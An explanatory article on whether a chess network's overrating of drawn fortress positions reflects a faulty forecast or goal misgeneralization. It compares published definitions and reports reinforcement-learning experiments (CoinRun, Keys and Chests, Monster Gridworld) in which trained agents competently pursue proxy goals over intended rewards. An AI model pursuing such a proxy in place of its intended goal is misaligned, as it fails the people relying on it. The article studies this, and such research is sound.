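# When a chess network misjudges a drawn position: wrong forecast or wrong goal?

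## How chess networks judge positions, and why drawn fortresses mislead them

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by looking ahead through possible continuations and scoring the positions it reaches. In today's strongest engines, a neural network trained on games does the scoring. These engines play far better than any human, yet they misjudge some positions that human players can work out. In one well-known kind, one side has many more pieces but no way to break through. The game is a draw with correct play, but an engine may rate it as nearly won.

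The error is relevant to AI safety because it has two possible explanations. The network may forecast the result badly, or it may have come to favour having more pieces for its own sake. The second would be a small case of goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what a chess network computes and which facts about chess its makers built into it.

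### Counting pieces

Material means the pieces a side has, which players usually count in points, with 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. A University of Vermont course page describes the difference between the two sides' totals as the naive way to evaluate a position and lists what it leaves out, such as mobility and king exposure. The approach is about as old as computer chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) proposed an approximate scoring function because he knew of no simple exact one and doubted that anyone would find one.

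For decades, strong chess programs scored positions using hand-written features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, did this. The program turned a position s into a list of features φ(s), such as material values, pawn structure and king safety. Each feature had a weight, and the score was the weighted sum φ(s)ᵀw. An alpha-beta search then looked for the line in which both sides play their best moves, skipping branches that could not change the result.

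Such a program explicitly counts material, using weights written in its code. Its programmers chose material as a stand-in for winning chances because the side with more material usually has the better chances. When a blockade makes an extra queen useless, the sum still includes the queen's value, and the score stays high unless another feature accounts for the blockade.

The top engines have since dropped this design. The Stockfish developers removed the last hand-written evaluation in version 16.1, released in 2024. Stockfish 19, from September 2026, uses a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero. Because the evaluation is learned, researchers can't read how it treats material in the code and have to test the network to find out.

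### A network trained on results

Most of the research on this question uses the design of AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017. One neural network takes in a position s and produces two outputs, (p, v) = f_θ(s), where θ is the network's adjustable weights. The policy p gives each legal move a probability. The value v is a single number that estimates the expected result for the player to move, from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win).

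The network receives a stack of grids that mark where each type of piece stands, now and over the last few moves, along with castling rights and some counters that matter for draws. It isn't given point values for the pieces, so it has to learn anything it computes about a queen's worth from training.

Training starts from random weights. The program plays both sides of a game, running a search before every move, and the search yields a probability for each move, collected in a vector π. When the game ends, the rules of chess fix the result z as −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts θ on positions from these games so as to reduce the loss

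l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² grows as the value estimate v moves away from the actual result z. The term −πᵀ log p is smallest when the policy p agrees with the search π. The last term discourages large weights, and some accounts leave it out. The improved network plays the next games, and training repeats. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran this cycle for 700,000 updates on 44 million games. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none.

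Material does not appear in this loss, but it can still influence v. Squared error is smallest when the estimate equals the average result. Suppose, hypothetically, that White wins 95 out of 100 games with a queen against a bishop and draws the other five. A network that cannot tell the draws from the wins minimizes its error by outputting 0.95 for all 100. Piece values can emerge from results alone. Silver and colleagues mention earlier work by Beal and Smith, in which a program started with random chess piece values and learned them purely by self-play.

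The label z is the result of one game between two copies of the same program, not the result under perfect play. If the defender in a drawn position usually errs and loses, the network learns a high value for the attacker. That value is a reasonable forecast of the program's own games, even though the position is a draw.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, is trained the same way. Its policy learns to match how often the search visited each move, and its value learns from the final result, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025). Unlike AlphaZero's, the value part of Leela's networks predicts win, draw and loss separately, as *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) explains. Subtracting the loss probability from the win probability gives a single number on AlphaZero's scale. The three probabilities hold more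 information than that number, since a value of 0 can mean a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing.

### How the search uses p and v

AlphaZero does not simply play the move with the highest p. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, set out the procedure. For every move a in a position s, the search stores the number of visits N(s,a), the average value Q(s,a) found so far, and the policy's probability P(s,a). Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the largest

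Q(s,a) + C(s) · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where N(s) counts the visits to the position as a whole and C(s) is a slowly growing factor that sets how much exploration takes place. A move scores well if it has turned out well so far, or if the policy favours it and the search has seldom tried it. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, the simulation stops and asks the network for p and v. The new p guides later simulations from there. The new v goes back up the line just followed and into the average for each move on it, counted from the side of whoever made the move.

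AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training. The visit counts from a search give the move probabilities π, and in match play the engine chooses the move with the most visits. Each position therefore has two estimates: the raw value, from one pass through the network, and the searched value, which averages the raw values of many later positions.

Silver and colleagues point out that when a search averages the network's estimates across a large tree, the errors tend to cancel, whereas alpha-beta search carries the biggest ones to the top. But errors cancel only if some estimates are too high and others too low. When White has a useless extra queen, White still has it in nearly every continuation, so a network that overrates the queen overrates nearly all of them.

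### What AlphaZero has exactly and what it estimates

AlphaZero's makers supplied the rules of chess in full, so a "world-model error" in AlphaZero cannot be a mistake about the rules. The search uses the rules to list the legal moves, work out the position after each move and recognise when a game has ended. If a simulation reaches checkmate or a draw under the rules, the search adds the exact result to the average in place of v.

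*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a contrasting design, MuZero, whose search uses a learned model instead of a rule book. One learned function turns the board into a list of internal numbers, and another updates those numbers for each imagined move. MuZero checks legality only for the move it is about to make. Its search can continue past checkmate and always uses the predicted value rather than the official score. MuZero played chess as well as AlphaZero. If it misjudged a drawn position, the fault might lie in its model of how the pieces move or in its estimate of the result.

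AlphaZero and Leela are always right about which moves are legal and what the result of a finished game is. Only their estimate of how an unfinished game will end can be wrong, so a world-model error in these engines is a wrong forecast of the result.

### Fortresses

*Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) describes a fortress as a position in which one side has more material but the other side's defence is impregnable, so neither can win if both play optimally. The stronger side can keep moving its pieces indefinitely without making progress.

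The 50-move rule often ends such a game. A player may claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move; in AlphaZero's version of the rules, the draw is automatic. That is 100 single moves, and one pawn push restarts the count. Each simulation adds at most one position to the tree, so a search of 800 simulations rarely looks far enough ahead for the exact score of 0 to replace the network's guesses.

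A program can contain the 50-move rule and still fail to foresee its effect. Guid and Bratko show this with Rybka, the top-rated program of 2006, which had the rule built in. They had it play the elementary ending of king and rook against king from 100 positions that White can win in 16 moves, against perfect defence. Searching ten single moves ahead, Rybka gave every winning position the same score, 4.92, moved without steady progress, and failed to mate within 50 moves in 19 of the games.

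An endgame tablebase lists the result, under perfect play, of every position with few enough pieces. Its makers calculate these results by working backwards from finished games. Silver and colleagues put the limit at six pieces, sometimes seven. AlphaZero did not use a tablebase. For fortresses with too many pieces for a tablebase, the verdict "drawn" usually rests on human analysis.

Self-play gives a network little practice with fortresses. Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero on a set of fortresses and similar puzzles, and it failed nearly all of them. They note that chess players had collected or composed these positions to trick computers. AlphaZero's own games had probably included nothing like them. Positions unlike those seen in training are called out of distribution. Learning to judge fortresses would also barely reduce the training loss. If a certain kind of fortress made up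 one training position in 10,000, rating it 0.95 instead of 0 would add about 0.00009 to the network's average squared error.

Networks judge some fortresses correctly. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress against Stockfish and drew. The paper's network, from the same family as Leela, gave the defender a 2.2% chance of winning, 76.3% of drawing and 21.5% of losing, which comes to −0.19 on the AlphaZero scale. Stockfish, after searching 11 billion positions, put the attacker ahead by 7 points, and its evaluation stayed above 3 for over 100 moves. The network's makers chose this one position to show the network at its best, but it proves that this kind of training can produce a network that recognises a fortress. According to the January 2026 notes for Stockfish 18, changes to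 its search also made it much better at evaluating fortresses.

### Whether to take the queen

A position that Guid and Bratko took from *Dvoretsky's Endgame Manual* illustrates the difficulty. White is to move and can capture the black queen on b6 with the knight on a4. A black pawn then recaptures the knight. White has gained 9 points of material and lost 3, leaving a queen against a bishop.

Dvoretsky concludes that the capture throws away the win. After 1.Na4xb6 c7xb6, Black threatens to close the position permanently by advancing a pawn to h4. White can try to prevent this with 2.h3-h4, but Black replies 2...g5xh4 3.Qb2-d2 h4-h3! 4.g2xh3 h5-h4. Each side has lost one more pawn, so White still leads by 6 points but can no longer break through.

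White could have won by declining the queen and playing Qb2-d2. The white king then heads for a4 via b3, and the knight goes from a4 to b3 via b2, d3 and c1. From there, White wins the black pawn on a5 and eventually the game. The plan takes many quiet moves to win a single pawn.

Every leading program of the time took the queen. In the resulting fortress, Rybka scored White 6.74 to 6.80 points ahead at every search depth from 2 to 20 single moves, close to the difference in value between a queen and a bishop. These programs had hand-written evaluations, so their behaviour alone doesn't show what a network learns from self-play.

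A network could arrive at the same move, though. Suppose that its policy gives the capture a probability of 0.9 and Qb2-d2 one of 0.02, that the average value after the capture stays at 0.8, and that C(s) is about 1.25. After 800 simulations spent on the capture, its total in the selection formula is about 0.84. The untried queen move, which starts with an average value of 0, has reached only about 0.71. The search will not try this move, which begins the winning plan, until it has run roughly a thousand simulations. If the engine then plays the capture and the game is drawn, the result z = 0 goes into the training data against a forecast of 0.8, and the loss pushes the value down. That correction depends on such positions turning up in self-play and on the defender holding them.

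The engine takes the queen and assigns White a high value, although the position is drawn and the value should be 0. This error can be interpreted in two ways.

On the forecast reading, the network aims at winning, or only predicts results, and it wrongly predicts how this game will end. In training, the side with a queen against a bishop nearly always won, and the network has not learned that this blockade is an exception. If the forecast were corrected, the engine would have no reason to prefer the capture to the slower plan that wins.

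Under the wrong-goal explanation, material and winning went together so often in training that the network came to favour material for its own sake. It would then tend to take the queen even if it correctly predicted that the capture leads to a draw and the slower plan to a win.

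## How published definitions of goal misgeneralization classify the error

Published definitions of goal misgeneralization differ on how to classify an engine that forfeits a win by taking the queen. Most are based only on a system's behaviour, so they can classify a network that favours material the same way as one that merely misjudges the position.

Many fortress errors fall outside the published definitions of goal misgeneralization. Once a fortress is on the board, no move wins, so an engine that rates the position at 0.8 and moves its pieces back and forth still gets the best available result, a draw. Judged by its results, it hasn't failed. The position from Dvoretsky's manual is a better test, because White could have won by declining the queen.

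### Low reward from purposeful play

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways such a program can fail in unfamiliar conditions. In a capability failure, it stops acting sensibly. In goal misgeneralization, it still acts capably but earns little of the reward it was trained to collect, apparently because it is optimizing a different one.

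Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

To make "acts capably" precise, Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction between agents and devices from Orseau and colleagues. An agent, in this technical sense, chooses actions to obtain some reward. A device is a fixed rule for turning each observation into an action. Take a trajectory τ, meaning the whole sequence of states and actions. The definition compares its probability under a mixture of possible agents with its probability under a mixture of possible devices:

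p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ, and η_agt(R) is the prior weight on R. The terms for a device d are defined the same way. Under the paper's Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories in the new environment.

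The researchers checked this on paths they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. Some paths took the shortest route to where the goal had been in training, although it had since moved. Their negative log probability was 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture, so the agent mixture fit them far better. Other paths imitated a capability failure by wandering at random unless they crossed a memorized route. Their negative log probability was 72 under the agent mixture and 69 under the device mixture, and the formula gave them a 7% chance of coming from an agent.

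A strong chess engine passes the agent test almost automatically. Suppose the devices are all possible fixed rules for choosing a move, weighted equally. Since positions in a game rarely repeat, this mixture assigns a game the same probability as random play. With 30 legal moves per turn, a particular sequence of 40 moves by one side has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁹. If a player trying to win would choose each of those moves half the time, the probability is about 10⁻¹². Even a small prior weight on the goal of winning therefore makes the agent mixture the better explanation.

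The remaining condition is low reward, which a draw from a winning position meets. So if an engine reliably takes the queen in positions like Dvoretsky's, this counts as goal misgeneralization under Definition 2.1. But the formula doesn't require R′ to differ from R, so a player who wants only to win, plays purposefully and misjudges a blockade also meets both conditions.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formula for inferring which reward the agent was pursuing:

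η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

The classification depends on how one models an agent. A popular model makes the probability of a trajectory τ proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is its total reward. Suppose for simplicity that White must either capture the queen, which leads to a draw with White 6 points ahead, or follow a slow plan, which wins after White has gained one pawn. An agent that values a win at 1 and a draw at 0 captures the queen with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. An agent that values material at 1 per point does so with probability 0.99. If the two goals start out equally likely, seeing the capture raises the probability of the material goal to 79%.

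The paper also mentions the option of training a learning algorithm to maximize R and seeing what it does. Suppose that nine out of ten networks trained to win take the queen, and that all networks trained to gain material do. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the material goal is then only 53%. The capture is little evidence of a different goal because this version allows for the mistakes that training to win tends to produce. Langosco and colleagues note that this option is intractable to compute, and that useful priors over objectives are hard to define in general.

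### Ability to pursue the intended goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues add the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. If it can't, they call the error a capability failure.

Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning to perform the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with the goal of performing that task if it already does so well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended goal in the test setting but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead. The model doesn't need to represent that other goal internally or want to pursue it.

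Classifying the queen capture requires an experiment in which researchers briefly train the network on similar fortresses and see whether it then finds Qb2-d2 and goes on to win. If it needs about as much training as a new network would, the original error was a capability failure. If it learns quickly, the error was goal misgeneralization, provided that its earlier play fits another goal, such as getting ahead in material.

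If the network improves quickly after training on a few hundred fortress games, that doesn't show whether its error was a wrong forecast or a wrong goal. The games might have corrected a belief by teaching the network that queens can't break through blockades, but they might also have reduced the value it places on having queens.

The definition also covers any learned function outside reinforcement learning, including the value network alone, whose intended task is to predict results. On fortresses, the network's output may be consistent with a different task, such as giving the usual result for that balance of material. If brief tuning would fix the predictions, the error counts as goal misgeneralization under this definition. The error involves no choice or preference, but the definition uses "goal" for any task that a system's outputs happen to solve.

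An experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that goal misgeneralization may be a matter of degree. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent collects apples for reward, avoids monsters and can pick up shields, which protect it but earn no reward. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always present and shields are useful, and then let it play for 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields even when this meant collecting fewer apples. It didn't always choose shields over apples, and Shah and colleagues place it in the middle of a spectrum between the intended goal and a complete preference for shields. A chess network could likewise overrate material to some degree while still mostly playing to win.

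### Transition models, reward models and values

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a position paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), informally distinguishes two ways a policy can fail outside its training distribution. In capability misgeneralization, the policy acts incompetently. In goal misgeneralization, it competently advances a high-level goal other than the intended one.

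Their illustration is a planner with two learned parts. A transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts each state from the previous state and action. A reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts the reward in each state. The planner simulates sequences of actions with the transition model, scores them with the reward model and picks the best. A more accurate transition model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, a more accurate transition model could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the planner gets better at reaching the wrong outcomes.

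AlphaZero doesn't divide into the same parts as Ngo and colleagues' planner. Its rules and final results are exact, so the error in a fortress is in the value v, which their planner doesn't have. Schrittwieser and colleagues' MuZero is a closer match because it learns its transitions, but it also relies on a learned value.

Langosco and colleagues write that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond" to understanding the environment's dynamics and its reward function, respectively. A value estimate depends on both. In chess, the probabilities of winning and losing depend on how the game will continue, while the reward sets the +1 and −1 that multiply them.

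Some alignment researchers hold that a value function is not part of a world model. They cite AlphaZero as an example because it keeps the rules of the game separate from its value network. They also argue that an agent takes an action because that action has a high value, almost by definition. Ordinary variables in a world model don't have this power over decisions, so anyone who thinks one of them is the value function has to explain how that variable, and not another, came to be connected to action. A world model may include a representation of the agent's own values, just as a person's mental map of their body includes their arm, but the representation is separate from the thing it represents. On this view, an error in the value function isn't a world-model error, even if every other part of the system is accurate.

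One argument against this view is that v is trained only to predict game results, so training rewards the network for rating queens highly only where queens go with wins. Its estimates can also be checked, like a weather forecast. If one of Leela's networks gives a 90% chance of winning in a dead-drawn fortress, that prediction is false. Finally, the engine prefers winning because the search favours moves with high values, not because of the value network itself. If a programmer reversed the rule so that the search minimized its own side's value, the same network would help the engine lose.

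A network trained to predict may still predict poorly in unfamiliar positions, and its errors there may be systematic. The value estimator in CoinRun also learned to predict reward, yet Langosco and colleagues describe it as assigning high value to a proxy. Even so, AlphaZero's v seems better described as a forecast by default, because its makers fixed what counts as a good result and the network learned only how often positions lead to one. The goal reading, on which the network favours material for its own sake, would require evidence that the network still favours material when it correctly predicts a draw.

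Ngo and colleagues also say that a policy plans towards "internally represented goals" if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They mention that AlphaZero learned human chess concepts, including king safety. But a network can represent a concept without favouring it. It might compute material because that helps with the prediction, just as a forecaster tracks air pressure.

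### Keys and Chests

The closest published analogue to the fortress error is Keys and Chests, another experiment by Langosco and colleagues. Keys, like chess pieces, are useful only as a means to something else.

An agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it reaches. When it reaches a chest while holding at least one key, it uses one key to open the chest. The agent receives a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for picking up keys.

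Each key could open one chest, and the training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent could do well by looking for keys and opening the chests it came across. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, while chests stayed closed. Training discounted reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a 100-step detour for extra keys reduced the value of a later chest by about 10%.

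Langosco and colleagues describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent may have learned it because keys were more frequent than opened chests and correlated with reward in training. They write that a plausible proxy objective is enough for their purposes and that other objectives might also explain the behaviour. They don't claim to have found a desire for keys inside the network. *Institutional AI* (2026) goes further by calling the result "instrumental goal confusion", which suggests that the agent mistook a means for an end.

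The behaviour also fits a mistake about how useful keys are. In training, nearly every key opened a chest. An agent that had learned "each key is worth one more chest" would collect surplus keys because it expected them to open more chests. The episodes with the inventory show that the agent mistook pictures of keys for keys it could reach, but not whether it pursued them for their own sake or for the chests it expected them to open.

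Measuring the agent's value estimate in mazes with surplus keys could show whether its forecast is wrong. If the estimate rises with each useless key, as though another chest were about to open, the agent has a false forecast. If the estimate stays correct and the agent collects the key anyway, something other than a false forecast is driving its actions. Langosco and colleagues compared values and actions in CoinRun and found that the two followed different proxies, but they did not make this comparison for Keys and Chests.

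The analogy with chess is imperfect because ignorance is a more natural explanation for the chess error than for the behaviour with the keys. An agent only has to count what is on the screen to see that a fourth key is useless in a maze with three chests, but an engine may have to rule out every plan for breaking through a fortress to see that a queen is useless there.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a new version of Keys and Chests with fixed numbers of keys and chests. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind, so the switch doesn't lower the maximum reward. When the researchers mixed test-type mazes into standard training, the agent continued to put too much effort into keys until these made up about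 10% of its training mazes, whereas 2% had been enough in the original CoinRun experiment. A tendency to overrate a means can evidently survive a fair amount of contrary experience, but the result doesn't show whether the tendency is a belief or a goal, since rare examples are slow to correct either one.

### False beliefs about what is reachable

Ngo and colleagues' planner suggests that better knowledge can make goal misgeneralization worse. In the doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) argues that correcting one kind of false belief reduces both capability failures and goal misgeneralization.

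Zhao studied planners that imagine future states and use them as targets. Some of these states are impossible, and others are possible but can't be reached from the agent's current state. In one test environment, for example, the agent can collect a sword and a shield. Once it has only the sword, it can no longer have only the shield, but its planner may still propose that as a target. In one experiment, about 3% of the targets were impossible and another 5% couldn't be reached from the current state.

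Zhao's remedy is an extra network that estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach a target, so that the planner can reject unreachable ones. Targets that the agent had reached in the same episode wouldn't teach this network to recognize unreachable ones, so Zhao also trained it on the planner's own proposals and on states from other episodes of the same task. This improved the performance of several kinds of planning agent.

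Zhao argues that judging more accurately whether a target is reachable reduces both types of failure. It reduces capability failures because these judgements require the agent to understand its own abilities, and it reduces goal misgeneralization because the planner becomes less likely to favour a bad target. This is an argument about how the terms apply, and the experiments did not count the two types of failure separately. They measured errors in the estimates, how often agents chose unreachable targets and how well they did on new tasks. Zhao also says the work did not build on Langosco and colleagues' distinction.

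The argument fits the fortress well, because an engine that takes the queen in order to win is in effect pursuing a checkmate that the blockade makes impossible.

Zhao's work also doesn't contradict Ngo and colleagues. The "goals" that Zhao's planners get wrong are intermediate targets, chosen to serve a task reward that stays the same, whereas Ngo and colleagues consider a planner whose final scoring of outcomes is biased. Better beliefs about what is reachable would help an engine that takes the queen in order to win, but not one that takes it in order to have more pieces, because the second engine already reaches its goal.

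### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Many recent papers still use the 2022 wording. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) quotes Langosco and colleagues' description unchanged, and *Institutional AI* uses their agents-and-devices framework. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a looser definition, in which an AI learns a goal that appears correct during training but turns out to be wrong at deployment. This definition includes no test of capability, and applying it to the queen capture would require already knowing which goal the network had learned.

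Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount, C. The risk of goal misgeneralization arises when distinguishing situations are rare in training and common in deployment. The researchers prove that if the share of distinguishing situations in training, α, is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, ε, then some policy good enough to pass training will pursue the proxy in deployment. They do not prove that training will find such a policy.

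In chess, material alone is a poor candidate for the proxy. A player who cared only about having more pieces would have no reason to give checkmate and would refuse every winning sacrifice, so ordinary training games would often penalize that goal. The proxy would have to combine winning with a large bonus for material. If a win is worth 1 and a draw 0, an engine that correctly predicted both results would choose a draw with 6 extra points over a win with 1 extra point only if each point were worth more than 0.2. A smaller bonus, combined with a correct forecast, doesn't explain the capture.

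In their experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues diagnose goal misgeneralization when an agent gets low return on the true goal and high return on the proxy. The queen capture meets that description whatever outcome the network predicted.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a stricter definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their formalism separates an agent's subjective model of the world from the utility it pursues, which is roughly the distinction between the forecast reading and the goal reading. They call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change of conditions in a given range. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is robustly capable with respect to the training objective U in training, but in the new conditions it is robustly capable with respect to some other objective Ũ and does very badly on U.

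Taken literally, this definition rules out every chess engine that plays imperfectly, so it has to be relaxed to near-optimal play. The result then depends on which new positions a researcher includes. If they are all like Dvoretsky's, a network with a wrong forecast acts just as one that prefers material would, and it meets the definition by coincidence. If they also include positions where the network correctly expects the capture to draw and another move to win, a network that was only mistaken should play the winning move, so no preference for material would fit all its choices.

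The table applies each definition to an engine that takes the queen in positions like Dvoretsky's and draws.

| Definition | If the forecast is wrong | If the network favours material for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
| Shah and colleagues | Goal misgeneralization if brief tuning would let it win; otherwise a capability failure | Depends on the same tuning test |
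| Ngo and colleagues | Capability failure if v counts as a prediction; goal misgeneralization if v counts as a reward model | Goal misgeneralization |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
| Friedl and colleagues, relaxed to near-optimal play | Not goal misgeneralization, if the positions are varied enough | Goal misgeneralization, if its play is near-optimal for that goal |

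## Why one value estimate fits both a wrong forecast and a wrong preference

A network's value estimate is a single number, and the network could produce the same number by misjudging the result or by favouring material. The estimate alone is therefore not enough to tell which happened.

### One equation with two unknowns

If a network only predicts results, its value for a position s is its estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing:

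V(s) = P(win) − P(loss)

A network that favours material could arrive at its value differently. Let P*(win) and P*(loss) be the correct probabilities, m(s) the material lead of the player to move, and k the bonus that the network adds for each point of that lead. Then

V(s) = P*(win) − P*(loss) + k · m(s)

Suppose the network rates a fortress at 0.8 when White has a queen against a bishop, a lead of 6 points. If it forecasts an 80% chance of a win and a 20% chance of a draw, the first formula gives 0.8. If it correctly forecasts a certain draw but has a k of 0.133, the second formula gives 0 + 6 × 0.133 ≈ 0.8. A 40% forecast of a win combined with a k of 0.067 also gives about 0.8, so the network could be both somewhat too optimistic and somewhat biased towards material.

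Many further observations would still fit both explanations. A second fortress with the same lead should get about 0.8 under either. In a fortress where White is only a rook ahead, the bonus would be 0.67, but a forecaster that had learned that bigger leads win more often would also lower its estimate.

The engine's capture of the queen in Dvoretsky's position doesn't distinguish a wrong forecast from a wrong preference either, because on both accounts it shows that the engine underrates the slow plan. An engine that rates the resulting fortress at 0.8 will prefer the capture only if it rates the slow plan below 0.8. If it correctly forecast that the plan wins, it would decline the queen whether it was a pure forecaster or had a k of 0.133, which is below the 0.2 per point needed to prefer the draw.

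Connecting the search to a tablebase would not help distinguish the two either. The exact result would replace the network's value, which would remove a material bonus along with any forecasting error.

The two accounts imply different value estimates in positions that the network forecasts correctly. The table compares two networks. One has no material bonus and is wrong only about fortresses, while the other forecasts everything correctly but has a material bonus with k = 0.133.

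| Position | Wrong only about fortresses | Correct forecasts plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Fortress, queen against bishop | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Certain draw with level material | 0 | 0 |
| King and two knights against king, a draw | 0 | 0.8 |
| Certain win for a side 6 points behind | 1 | 0.2 |
| Certain win for a side 6 points ahead | 1 | 1.8 |

Two knights can't force checkmate against a lone king, so the third position is a draw despite a lead of 6 points. A network that rates it at 0 doesn't add 0.133 per point in every position. In the last row, the formula gives a value above 1, which is AlphaZero's maximum, so a bonus would have to shrink as a win became more certain.

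Another useful test would compare a fortress with a won position that has the same material. If the network rated both at 0.95, it could not be combining correct forecasts with a fixed bonus, because the won position should then score a full point higher, or at least reach the maximum. Equal ratings would suggest that the network cannot distinguish the positions. More direct evidence would come from experiments that hold the forecast fixed, or from networks that output win, draw and loss separately.

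A defender of the goal reading could respond to a failed prediction by saying that the bonus applies only in certain positions. But if the bonus can be any function b(s), it can fit every possible set of values, because it can always equal the difference between the network's value and the correct one. The forecast reading has the same freedom, since any value from −1 to 1 corresponds to some set of probabilities. A separate bonus for every position is just a list of the network's errors, so the goal reading can predict something only if the bonus follows a simple rule.

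### How a pure forecaster comes to overrate material

Suppose that White wins 950 of 1,000 training positions with a queen against a bishop, and that the other 50 are drawn fortresses. A network that detects only the material does best by rating them all at the average result, 0.95, which gives a mean squared error of

0.95(1 − 0.95)² + 0.05(0.95)² = 0.0475

This network overrates every fortress without having any preference for queens.

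Learning to recognize fortresses would reduce the network's error only slightly. A network that rated all these positions at 0.5 would have an error of 0.25. Learning that a queen usually beats a bishop removes 0.2025 of that. Learning to recognize fortresses removes the remaining 0.0475 and is much harder.

However, the 50 fortresses cause 95% of the error that remains after the first lesson. Each contributes 0.9025, compared with 0.0025 for each win. A network with enough capacity and examples could reduce its error by learning the exception, which fits the finding that some networks judge some fortresses correctly.

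The network could have acquired a preference even though the loss rewards only accurate prediction, because a training target doesn't fix what a network learns. Langosco and colleagues stress that a model optimized for one objective may pursue a proxy instead. In one of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, although training had rewarded reaching yellow objects and reaching lines equally.

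Learned proxies are expected to be easier to learn than the intended objective, and often to provide more frequent feedback. Material meets both conditions because a network can easily count pieces, and the count changes many times during a game that has only one result.

A network could develop a preference for material, but the loss works against it wherever fortresses appear in training. If a network correctly valued a draw at 0 and then added 0.8 for material, its squared error would be 0.64. It could remove that error by dropping the bonus, without learning any more chess. A network that couldn't recognize the fortress would have a harder error to correct. A poor forecast is therefore the more likely cause when a network keeps overrating a kind of fortress it has often seen in training. The loss doesn't correct either fault in positions unlike any in training.

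### Inferring a goal from behaviour

The fortress tie is a small case of a general problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its actions. A reward function is identifiable if the observations leave only one candidate.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate two sources of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability concerns differences between rewards that never affect behaviour, such as adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number. They also put constant rewards in this category, since an agent that receives the same reward everywhere might do anything. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the same actions are optimal under two different rewards in the environments observed so far.

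In the paper's grid example, an agent always takes the shortest route to square x. It may value only x, or also place a smaller value on square y, which lies on one of the shortest routes. Moving the walls shows which is true. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, it values y, and the distances indicate how much.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment freely can recover an agent's reward to any desired accuracy, apart from its units. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states, then offers the agent a choice between staying in another state s and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. The α at which the agent switches gives the value of s. Because the experimenter can test many states at once and halve the range of α each time, the number of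 experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

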